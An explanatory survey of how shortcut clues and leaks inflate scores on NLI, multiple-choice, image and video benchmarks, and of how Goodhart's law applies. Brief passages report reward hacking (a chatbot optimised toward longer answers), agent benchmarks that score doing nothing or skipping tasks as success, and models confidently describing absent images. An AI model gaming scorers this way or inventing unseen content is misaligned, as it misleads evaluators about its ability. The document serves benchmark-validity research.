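In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts edit test examples slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. A model's consistency is the share of pairs in which it gets both versions right. When the answer changes, a model that ignores the edited part can't get both right, as in Niven and Kao's rebalanced argument test.

Román Jaimes automated the process for training data in December 2025. Jaimes picked SNLI examples with strong giveaway phrases and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini edit the premise until the label changed. For example, where the hypothesis says that the boys are outside, the edited premise puts them on a trampoline inside. GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked each edit, and Jaimes dropped it if there was any disagreement. Training ELECTRA-small further on 14,631 such pairs, mixed with ordinary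 SNLI examples, raised its consistency from 63.5 to 81.0 percent and lowered its SNLI accuracy by only one point, to 88.4 percent.

The test pairs came from the same editing process and targeted many of the same phrases, so part of the gain may come from learning how GPT-5 mini edits. The edits also leave a clue. The phrase "nobody is" originally appeared only in contradictions, which the method turns into entailments. After editing, the phrase appears equally often in contradictions and entailments but still never in neutral pairs.

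Edited training data has not always helped models on other tests. Huang, Liu and Bowman reported in 2020 that models trained on SNLI generalised no better when the training data included counterfactual examples, which are examples edited to change the label.

### Writing examples to fool a model

Nie and colleagues tried to keep the clues out while the examples were being written. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), published in 2020, a crowd worker received a premise and a label and had to write a hypothesis that a trained model would mislabel. Other people checked the label. The researchers ran three rounds, each against a stronger model than the one before. A worker who needs a contradiction gains little by writing "nobody", because a model trained on SNLI already associates the word with contradiction.

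Bowman and Dahl objected in 2021 that collecting test sets adversarially hides their problems instead of fixing them. Bowman develops the argument in a set of slides, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. A good test should cover the variety of the language, isolate the skills that the task needs and contain no artifacts. Collecting only a model's failures makes a test hard without ensuring any of this. The best models will score badly on such a test by construction, so it won't look broken even if it is.

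The method also distorts rankings. The model that workers wrote against scores zero by design, and similar models score low regardless of ability. Ovcharov's results on filtered questions suggest the same effect. GPT-5.6 agreed with Haiku's choices less often than any other model that read the options, and lost the least accuracy to the filter. Across 11 models, those that answered more like Haiku tended to lose more, though the correlation was moderate (0.58).

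Bowman's third objection is that a model's absolute score on a test made up only of questions that models get wrong doesn't measure its command of the language. Everybody makes some mistakes, so anyone would score zero on a test made up only of the questions they get wrong, however well they know the language. Bowman worries that researchers will cite low scores as evidence that language technology doesn't work, and that companies using it will then stop listening to them.

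These objections apply to test sets. Bowman considers adversarial writing promising for training data and for finding a model's weaknesses. For tests, Bowman recommends deciding which language phenomena matter, hiring careful workers to collect a representative sample, and checking it thoroughly. Such tests would be small, but models that have already learned a language from other text no longer need a large training set with each test.

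### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) set a precise target for the repairs in *Competency Problems*, arguing that no single word in a test of language understanding should give any information about the answer. In real film reviews, "amazing" usually signals praise, but a competent reader knows that it can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any one word, so that a system has to work out how the words combine.

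They model human writing habits as rejection sampling. Imagine a writer who draws examples at random from a perfectly balanced supply. When a given word turns up with the "wrong" label, the writer throws the example away with probability r and draws again. With two labels, half of the examples containing the word have the favoured label and all of these survive, while only a share 1 − r of the other half does. The favoured label's share of the surviving examples is:

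(1/2) / [1/2 + (1 − r)/2] = 1 / (2 − r)

With no bias, r is 0 and the share is one half. If the writer always rejects examples with the other label, r is 1 and the word becomes a perfect clue. With three labels, the share is 1/(3 − 2r), so a writer who discards half of the unwanted examples raises it from one third to one half. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model reasonably approximates the results, not that people write this way. Collecting more data from the same writers makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it, because the share stays the same.

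To detect it, they use a standard test that compares a word's observed share of one label, p̂, with the expected share, p₀, given that the word occurs n times:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

Take a word that occurs 1,000 times in SNLI, 50 percent of the time with one label:

z = (0.500 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 1,000) = 0.167 / 0.0149 ≈ 11.2

The observed share is about 11 standard errors above the expected one. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and some would seem linked to a label by chance, so Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. A word with a 50 percent share passes that threshold once it occurs about 200 times. So if "nobody is" were common enough, splitting it evenly between two of the three labels, as in Román Jaimes's edits, would still leave a detectable clue.

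Pointwise mutual information, the measure Gururangan and colleagues used, depends only on the share of a word's examples that have a given label, apart from smoothing. The z-statistic can also be high for very common words that appear only slightly more often with one label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z-values for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment. A high z means that the association is real, but it may be too weak to help a model much.

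Gardner and colleagues therefore tested whether models respond to such words. They took a model trained on SNLI, gave it single words as input, and compared its predictions for the 50 words with the highest z for each label with its predictions for the 50 lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural. The top words also include obvious clues such as "nobody", so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the subtler ones.

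The theory also suggests editing examples so that the label changes about half the time, whichever words the edit touches, because the new label then no longer depends on the words. Gardner and colleagues compared two sets of edited examples. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, edits changed the answer about 43 percent of the time for a typical word, and nearly all the detectable clues disappeared from the edited questions. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had as many clues as the originals. The proof assumes that edits to different words are independent, which real edits are not, so Gardner and colleagues offer the result as a guideline.

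### How much balance is too much?

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some clues and can help models generalise, but argue that balancing single words isn't enough. Consider four training examples for judging whether a phrase is positive:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the data meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still get every example right by memorising the word pairs, but it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding each phrase again with the opposite label, which would leave the model nothing to learn. The same happens with any dataset if a researcher balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and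 Stanovsky leave open whether balancing combinations up to some intermediate length would remove all the clues but keep the patterns a model should learn.

For NLI, a natural place to stop removing clues is the point where the hypothesis alone no longer predicts the label. A researcher could get there by pairing every hypothesis with three premises, one for each label, much as Goyal and colleagues paired pictures. A model could still learn how the two sentences relate, but clues that depend on both, such as word overlap, would remain.

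Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that full balance would be undesirable even if it were possible. People leave much of what they mean unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive gifts, or that a question about the US president means the current one. Models trained on fully balanced data would not learn these defaults. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want models to unlearn.

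This is a good argument about training a system for general use, but a weaker one about testing inference. In an NLI test, a model that relies on its defaults when the premise supports a different answer gets the item wrong, as McKenna and colleagues' models did.

Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather let models decline to answer when the context is insufficient. They gave a RoBERTa model trained to judge film reviews a sentence saying that the movie turned out different from what the writer had thought, to the writer's great surprise. It labelled the sentence positive with 99.99 percent confidence, although the surprise could have been a bad one.

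They also suggest that researchers give a general model an instruction and at most a few examples, instead of training models on large labelled datasets. That keeps the model from learning the writers' habits, but it doesn't make the test valid, since GPT-5.6 was given only an instruction in Ovcharov's study.

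## Do the tests used on today's AI systems have the same flaw?

Many of today's tests have the same flaw, and a few give away more answers than SNLI did. Researchers now compare AI models largely on multiple-choice questions, some about images or videos. On several of these tests, a small trained model picks the right answer most of the time without seeing the question, and leading models answer many image questions without the image. Researchers disagree about how much of this is a fault in the tests, because a strong model can sometimes work out the missing question from the answer options.

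### Answer options without the question

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, to choose the right answer from the options alone. They used a test's own training set if it had one. Otherwise they trained the model on a random half of the test questions and scored it on the other half.

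The last column of the table applies the crude model used earlier for SNLI, in which a classifier finds a reliable clue in some share of the questions and guesses on the rest:

share with a clue = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Test | Content | Guessing | Options only | Share with a clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | Cleaned version of HellaSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |
| HellaSwag | What happens next in a scene | 25 | 87 | 83 |
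| TruthfulQA, version 2 | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| MMMU-Pro | College-level questions about images | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU, with more options | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 25 | 39 | 19 |

By the same calculation, hypothesis-only RoBERTa found a clue in about 58 percent of SNLI examples. That is a smaller share than in the first three tests in the table and a far larger share than in MMLU, whose questions come from exams written for people.

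In 2025, Chizhov and colleagues found that models prompted with an instruction could score up to 70 percent on HellaSwag from the answer options alone. They selected a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag, on which prompted models did worse without the question. But a classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained to answer from the options alone did better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. Ovcharov's filtered legal questions failed in a similar way. In both cases, questions checked against one kind of guesser still contained clues that another kind could use.

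TruthfulQA has a similar history. Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 that a system could do well on its four-option questions by picking the odd one out. The test's makers responded with a version that has only one wrong option per question, so that no option stands out. The classifier still scored 83 percent on this version, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Wrong options written by language models seem to add clues. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number of options from four to ten, which lowered the guessing rate but raised the share of questions with a clue from about 19 to 34 percent. Chandak and colleagues also tested YourBench, a program that has a language model write both the questions and the options from a document. The classifier scored 61 percent on YourBench's imitation of MMLU, against 39 percent on the original. In Proebsting and Poliak's study, hypotheses written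 by GPT-4 also contained stronger clues than those written by crowd workers.

The 51 percent result on MMMU-Pro may be inflated. The benchmark presents each question in two forms, as text with images and as a screenshot, and Chandak and colleagues pooled them. If the random split put one form of a question in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier could have memorised some answers. But MMMU-Pro's creators had already removed questions that text-only models could answer, so a result anywhere near 51 percent would still mean that many clues survived.

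When Chandak and colleagues prompted the same Qwen3-4B model instead of training it, it scored only 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. They also point out that a model does not necessarily use these clues when it can see the question, as earlier experiments on NLI had shown.

### Guessing the missing question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that some success at answering from the options alone is legitimate. They gave 12 large language models 1,000 items from each of three tests, with and without the question. Given only the options, all 12 did better than guessing, and GPT-5 scored 55.7 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions.

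Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 of these texts by strategy, and some strategies were plainly shallow. One model chose "1.5" because it was the "messiest" number. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose between a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle without seeing the question, which asked which item would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. It correctly chose the engine, but only because the other items belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model switched to the glass bottle, which was wrong.

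More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real one 83 percent of the time when it answered correctly and 9 percent when it answered wrongly. On MMLU the figures were 77 and 13 percent. Balepur and colleagues conclude that options-only accuracy can't by itself show that a test or a model is flawed. The students in Powers and Wilson's SAT study had done much the same with missing passages.

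The match between guessed and real questions is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model picks the right option for a bad reason and then makes up a question to fit it, that question will resemble the real one more often than a question made up to fit a wrong option. Some of the gap between 83 and 9 percent would therefore appear even if no model had inferred anything. Balepur and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in training. Asking for written reasoning raised options-only accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and test, though it might be expected to help a model that was reconstructing the question step by step.

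*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into an automatic check. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) answer each item from the options alone and then guess the question. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only when the majority answer is right and the guessed question is wrong. On TruthfulQA, it flagged 6 percent of items, compared with 83 percent when every correct options-only answer counted. The check still found shortcuts in 31 percent of HellaSwag and 34 percent of GoldenSwag, which supports Chandak and colleagues' finding that the cleaning did not work.

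People agreed with BenchMarker's judge, GPT-5, on 82 percent of 271 items about whether the guessed question matched the original. A judge that always answered that there was no shortcut would have agreed with people on 64 percent. This tests only the comparison of the two questions and does not show how the models chose their answers.

The 6 percent for TruthfulQA is hard to reconcile with Turner and Kurzeja's success in picking the odd one out. TruthfulQA's options tend to repeat the subject of the question, so a model can often reconstruct the question even if it could have answered without it. Since the models guessed the question after answering, the check would miss many items on which they had used a shortcut. The true figure for TruthfulQA is probably between 6 and 83 percent.

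Shortcuts of the kind BenchMarker reports seem to have little effect on scores when models see the whole question. Across all 12 tests, ten models averaged 77 percent both on items with a reported shortcut and on the rest. Removing those items did not change the models' ranking.

### Scoring without a list of options

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options. A model answers the question in its own words, and a second model, which has the correct answer, judges whether the answers match. They tested this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check exactly. They measured agreement with the program's results using Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. Matching by a very small model reached 0.97, while scoring on a multiple-choice version of the same problems reached only 0.26. Most of the multiple-choice disagreements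 were problems that the model got right with options and wrong without them.

This method necessarily removes clues that come from the options alone. However, it works only when a question has one identifiable answer without its options, so it fails for questions such as "Which of the following is true?" Chandak and colleagues suggest filtering out or rewriting such questions, which would change what the test covers.

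*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) keeps the answer options but combines those from several questions about the same passage into one list. The model then assigns an answer to each question. A clue that an option "looks right" is less useful here, because the list also contains the right answers to the other questions.

On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5 to 92.3 percent and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4 to 46.7 when the chance of guessing correctly dropped from one in four to one in twenty. Fewer lucky guesses explain part of the decline, but after correcting for guessing, Qwen2.5-7B still fell from about 61 to 44 percent. Multiple choice therefore seems to inflate the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones.

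### Image questions without the image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six tests of visual understanding and left the rest of each prompt unchanged. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Their "mirage score" is a ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The four models averaged 70 to 80 percent on this measure, and the six tests ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with medical tests at the upper end.

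The models often gave no sign that anything was missing. On a separate set of 200 questions with no images, the models Asadi and colleagues tested confidently described the nonexistent picture more than 60 percent of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave the number of a Texas license plate. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests they used. Telling a model that the image is missing may therefore lead researchers to underestimate how well it can answer without one.

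The mirage score is hard to interpret because it does not correct for guessing. One of the six tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 80 percent with the scans and 50 percent by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 62.5 percent, even if the questions contained no clues.

Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, handle this better in a study of video tests. They subtract chance from both scores:

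share kept above chance = (accuracy without video − chance) / (accuracy with video − chance)

They gave Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model from 2026, the questions and options from six tests, with and without the video.

| Test | Chance | Without video | With video | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 47.6 | 80.6 | 45% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 49.4 | 74.7 | 32% |
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 | 30% |
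| LVBench | 25.0 | 40.4 | 84.1 | 26% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 68.2 | 25% |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 37.8 | 82.6 | 12% |

On average, the model kept 51 percent of its accuracy without the video, but only 29 percent of its advantage over chance. When it had the video but neither the question nor the options, it scored at about chance, so a habit of favoring certain answer letters can't explain the accuracy it kept without the video. A simple rule based only on the wording of the questions and options, with no model, beat chance by 3 to 10 points.

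The same correction lowers the mirage scores on MicroVQA, one of Asadi and colleagues' tests, which has five-option questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 got 43.8 percent right without the images and 61.5 percent with them, for a mirage score of 71 percent. After subtracting chance, it kept 57 percent of its advantage over guessing when the images were removed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1 percent without images and 68.8 percent with them, so it kept 25 percent. The images added 36.7 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score, more than the 32.1 it got without them, although Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without images exceeded what the images added for every model and test. These scores come from a later cleaning step, which may have used separate runs.

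That cleaning step removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 23 to 26 percent of the questions in three tests. Luck accounts for a good part of the loss, since at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on about 49 percent of questions (1 − 0.8³). The remaining questions are also biased against the models used to select them, much like the Hard subsets of SNLI. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent with the images, below the 20 percent expected from guessing.

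*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder filter. The researchers gave five of the smaller current models the text of 23,250 questions from 18 image tests, eight times each and without the images. Accuracy averaged 66.7 percent on AI2D, which asks about school science diagrams, and 51.2 percent on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. The researchers then removed the 40.7 percent of questions that the models got right more than half the time, or more than 80 percent of the time for yes-or-no questions.

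They then removed questions that nearly every model could answer with the image, and questions with faulty answers. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 percent, but their ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 before and after. So the clues may affect how well models seem to see more than which model seems best. But the 27 models ranged from small ones that run on a laptop to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and almost any reasonable test would put most of them in the same order. Among the three leading models in Asadi and colleagues' study, cleaning changed the order on two out of three tests.

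Other image questions need only general knowledge, such as the usual color of a sidewalk. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,000 questions from each of three image tests by what would be enough to answer them: the text alone, the image alone, either one, or only both together.

### A test that passes, with reservations

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) built a test that models fail without the image. They collected 540 images from 21 existing tests and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. Three of the four built on the image's original question, and the fourth was based only on the image. Without the images, six small open-weight models scored between 1 and 9 percent.

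Guessing among a few options would score much higher than this, so the models either had no options to choose from or declined to answer. Scores on the original questions, which came from tests including AI2D, also dropped to between 5 and 9 percent without the images. Yuan and colleagues' models scored 66.7 percent on AI2D's text. This difference suggests that much of the improvement comes from how Singla and colleagues asked and graded the questions, rather than from better questions.

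They also did not run the closed models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the images, although larger models have probably learned more that would help them guess. Human reviewers corrected 42.8 percent of the generated answers to the questions written from the image alone, so a test can require models to use the image and still have unreliable answers.

### An agent that does nothing

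Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools instead of picking an option, have their own version of the majority baseline. tau-bench puts an agent in the role of a customer-service worker, and its airline part includes requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, because the scoring counted doing nothing as a correct refusal. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35 percent. Newer agents may well pass far more, but the first 38 points would still be little evidence that they understand ticketing rules. The paper also used a checklist to examine ten agent tests, and found faulty tasks in seven and faulty scoring in seven. On one of them, SWE-Lancer, an agent could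 score 100 percent without completing any task.

### Clues and leaked questions

A leaked test item is a question that a model has already seen in training, often with its answer. Leaks and clues can both produce a high score when part of the input is missing, but a leak helps only with questions the model has memorised, while a clue also helps with questions it has never seen, because the same pattern runs through the whole test.

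*BenchMarker* searches the web for each question together with its correct answer and reports leaks separately. The table shows its results beside Chandak and colleagues' classifier scores, all as percentages.

| Test | Options-only classifier (chance) | Items with a shortcut, BenchMarker | Items found online |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 87 (25) | 31 | 0 |
| GoldenSwag | 93 (25) | 34 | 0 |
| MMLU | 39 (25) | 12 | 45 |
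| MMLU-Pro | 41 (10) | 12 | 24 |

The search found no items online from the tests with the strongest clues, while nearly half of MMLU was online, often as flashcards and study aids. Finding no items doesn't prove that no model trained on HellaSwag, whose data file has been public since 2019. The search also missed many items that people found by hand.

*BenchMarker* concludes that leaked items tend to raise scores. The MMLU results fit this conclusion, as ten models averaged 85 percent on the items found online and 75 percent on the rest. But in eight of the 12 tests, the models did somewhat better on the items that the search had not found. Leaked questions may also be easy or well known, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of memorization.

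When a leading model is tested without the image or video, its score mixes the two faults. Piercy and colleagues decline to call their results memorisation because nobody outside Google knows what Gemini trained on. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. The model may have remembered particular questions, or only what the test's questions are usually like.

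Training a model older than the test can separate memorised answers from clues in the questions. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model released about nine months before ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained it on 100,000 of ReXVQA's questions and answers without the X-rays. On a private set of test questions, it beat every leading model that was given the images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The small model could not have memorised the private questions, so it must have learned patterns that the test shares with its training data. The comparison with the other models is uneven because only the small model was trained on ReXVQA, but that training is how it learned the clues.

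The two faults also call for different repairs. Asadi and colleagues recommend private or regularly updated tests, which would limit leaks. But a private test written the same way as the public questions would keep the same clues, as ReXVQA's private questions did. Removing the clues would not stop a test from leaking once its makers publish it.

### How often do test makers check?

Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring problems in the choice of tasks and scoring methods that undermine the conclusions researchers draw from the scores. *BenchMarker* surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23 percent reported no quality control. The other 77 percent may not have included a partial-input baseline, since checking grammar or labels would also count as quality control.

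Piercy and colleagues want every video test to come with two extra scores, one from a model that has not seen the video and one from a simple rule that uses no model. Poliak and colleagues made much the same request for SNLI and MNLI in 2018.

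## Was the flaw there before any model was optimized?

Crowd workers' habits left clues in SNLI and MNLI that weakened both tests before anyone trained a model on either dataset, though the clues raised scores only once models had trained on the data. The systems that later climbed the rankings made most of their gains on the examples where the known clues don't help. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target, is a common explanation for misleading test scores, but it explains only part of what happened in NLI.

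### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and distinguishes four ways this can happen. The paper doesn't discuss NLI, so the examples in the table are only one way to apply its scheme.

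| Variant | How the proxy fails | Illustration from NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal | The system with the best SNLI score is probably good at inference, but probably also unusually good at using the clues |
| Extremal | Selection moves the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds | A person with a high score has understood both sentences, but a network that has studied 550,000 labelled pairs may have got there another way |
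| Causal | Somebody raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal | Training on SNLI's own pairs teaches a network the writers' habits, which raises its score without improving its inference |
| Adversarial | Somebody with different goals exploits the proxy | A company that wants good publicity tunes its system to the clues |

In one of their examples of a causal effect, Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Two tests that used to rank students in much the same order will then do so less. Training on SNLI is similar, since part of what a network learns is how to take this particular test.

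*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example closer to these clues. A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's answers as a stand-in for human judgment. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, the reward model may learn to favour length, and a chatbot optimized against it will write longer answers that are no better. Length is also a clue in SNLI, because neutral hypotheses tend to be long. But a system taking the test can't lengthen the hypotheses, so optimization changes what the system has learned but not the test items.

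A well-known case of the adversarial variant comes from computer vision. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) mention in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, an image recognition test, to make its products look better in marketing. A network learns the clues in SNLI without anyone intending to cheat, because using them reduces its errors in ordinary training.

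### Did the score ever track the ability?

In all four variants of Goodhart's law, the proxy tracks the goal to some extent before anyone optimizes it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. If a test score had nothing to do with inference, there would be no relationship for optimization to weaken, and the law would not apply.

From the beginning, SNLI scores reflected both inference and cues in the hypothesis alone. A system that reasoned well about both sentences would score near the top, and one that guessed would get a third of the answers right, but a program that sees only the hypothesis gets 67 percent.

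Formal work on Goodhart's law treats this kind of mixture as a sum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the following model, which one can also read as a goal equal to the measure plus a discrepancy of the opposite sign:

measure = goal + discrepancy

For most of their results they assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Let ε be the size of the discrepancy's typical variation divided by that of the goal. Before any optimization, the correlation between the measure and the goal is:

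correlation = 1 / √(1 + ε²)

If the discrepancy varies as much as the goal does, ε is 1 and the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71. If it varies three times as much, the correlation is 0.32. The correlation never reaches zero, so this model cannot describe a proxy that is unrelated to the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang model optimization as keeping only the options that score highest on the measure, such as the top 1 percent, and checking whether the measure still correlates with the goal among them. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation has vanished and strong if it has turned negative. The outcome depends on how often the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is extreme. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, the correlation fades very slowly as selection gets stricter. If extreme discrepancies are more common, even a measure that correlates 0.99 with the goal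 can become counterproductive when fewer than the top 14 percent of options are selected.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. Write *a* for the variance of the goal, *b* for the variance of the discrepancy and *c* for their covariance, which is negative if the discrepancy tends to be low where the goal is high. The correlation at the start is then:

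correlation = (a + c) / √[a(a + b + 2c)]

This can be negative. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, it is −0.5/√2, or about −0.35. Such a test would be worse than useless from the day it was written, because better reasoners would tend to score lower. For normally distributed quantities, however, Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that *a* is larger than *b* when they prove their result about the goal. The size of the covariance *c* can't exceed √(ab), which is then smaller than *a*, so *a* + *c* is always positive. Their assumption therefore excludes proxies that are negatively correlated with the goal before any optimization.

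SNLI is not such a case. Networks that are good at finding clues have generally been good at the rest of the task too. RoBERTa does better than fastText when it is given only the hypothesis, and far better than earlier networks on the Hard examples.

NLI tests also differ from these models in that both accuracy and the help that clues can give have a ceiling. The best credible hypothesis-only score on SNLI is about 72 percent. A system that scores 67 percent may not use the premise at all, but one that scores 92 percent must. If hypothesis clues are the only concern, a higher score is therefore better evidence that a system uses the premise, which is the reverse of what Goodhart's law would suggest. The argument doesn't cover shortcuts that use both sentences, such as word overlap, because nobody has shown the most they can raise a score.

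### Does a proxy that starts out flawed need its own category?

Nobody seems to have argued in print for or against adding a category for such proxies to the four variants. Several authors imply a position by how they sort their examples.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) distinguishes the problem that every metric is only a proxy from the problem that people game metrics. Raji and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their main example from language research is GLUE, a collection of tests that includes MNLI. They criticise its choice of tasks, which began with an informal survey of colleagues that produced 30 proposals, and they list annotation artifacts among the limits of its data. They discuss the race for the highest score separately, as a misuse by the research community. By this reasoning, the artifacts would be a problem even if nobody had ever competed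 on MNLI.

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reports both faults. The ten systems studied, all from the public ranking for the HotpotQA dataset, answer questions and pick out the sentences that support each answer. The automatic scores that researchers use for such explanations agreed poorly with people's ratings. The scores also became less informative the more often researchers used them, and Schuff and colleagues use the term Goodhart's law only for this second finding.

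Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme covers some flaws of this kind. In a case they call "Ignored Additional Cause", several factors produce the metric and the goal accounts for only some of them. For NLI, the extra factor would be familiarity with the clues. They don't treat this case as a separate variant, but say it makes regressional effects worse, or leads to extremal ones, once somebody selects on the metric. Before then, nothing has collapsed, so by their definition there is no Goodhart effect.

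Educational testing already has a term for the remaining case. The psychologist Samuel Messick used "construct-irrelevant variance" for differences in scores that come from something other than the ability the test is supposed to measure. One form is construct-irrelevant easiness, in which stray clues in the questions let some test-takers answer correctly without that ability. This closely describes SNLI. Since the term exists, a fifth variant of Goodhart's law would add little, and it would obscure the one thing the four variants have in common, that optimization causes the problem.

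### Who was optimizing what?

Four different groups or processes have optimized something in the history of these tests, at different times and with different effects on the data.

Bowman and colleagues wanted a large set of examples from which a network could learn inference. Their proxy for a good example was whether the sentence fitted its label. Crowd workers wrote the sentences, and other workers voted on the fit. The writers had good reason to work quickly, and writing that somebody is asleep satisfies the proxy with almost no effort. Manheim and Garrabrant call this pattern a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the reward. The comparison is a little unfair to the workers, who delivered what the instructions asked for, but it does show that Goodhart's law may have applied before any model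 was trained. The workers were optimizing the fit between sentence and label, and test accuracy didn't yet exist.

Then came training, which uses the clues because they help and leaves the data as it was.

Researchers choose among designs by their test scores, so luck alone can mislead them. Suppose 20 systems are equally good, with a true accuracy of 86 percent. On SNLI's 9,824 test pairs, the standard error of each score is about 0.35 points, so the best of 20 independent scores would be too high by about 0.65 points on average. In practice the effect is smaller, because systems tend to make the same mistakes. A more serious worry is that, over the years, researchers may come to prefer designs that happen to suit one test set.

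Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses an attempt to measure how much years of reuse had inflated scores on ImageNet. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new pictures by the original method and retested well-known models. The models did about 11 to 14 percent worse, but their order stayed the same, and the newer, more accurate ones lost less. If reuse had caused the drop, newer models should not have lost less, so Recht and colleagues attributed it to small differences in how they had collected the pictures.

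Repeating that experiment on SNLI would not reveal the clues, since new workers given the same instructions would presumably write the same kinds of sentences. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish internal validity, which lets researchers infer a model's accuracy on fresh examples of the same kind, from content validity, which lets them infer something about the task in general. Even if SNLI had perfect internal validity, its scores would still overstate how well systems draw inferences.

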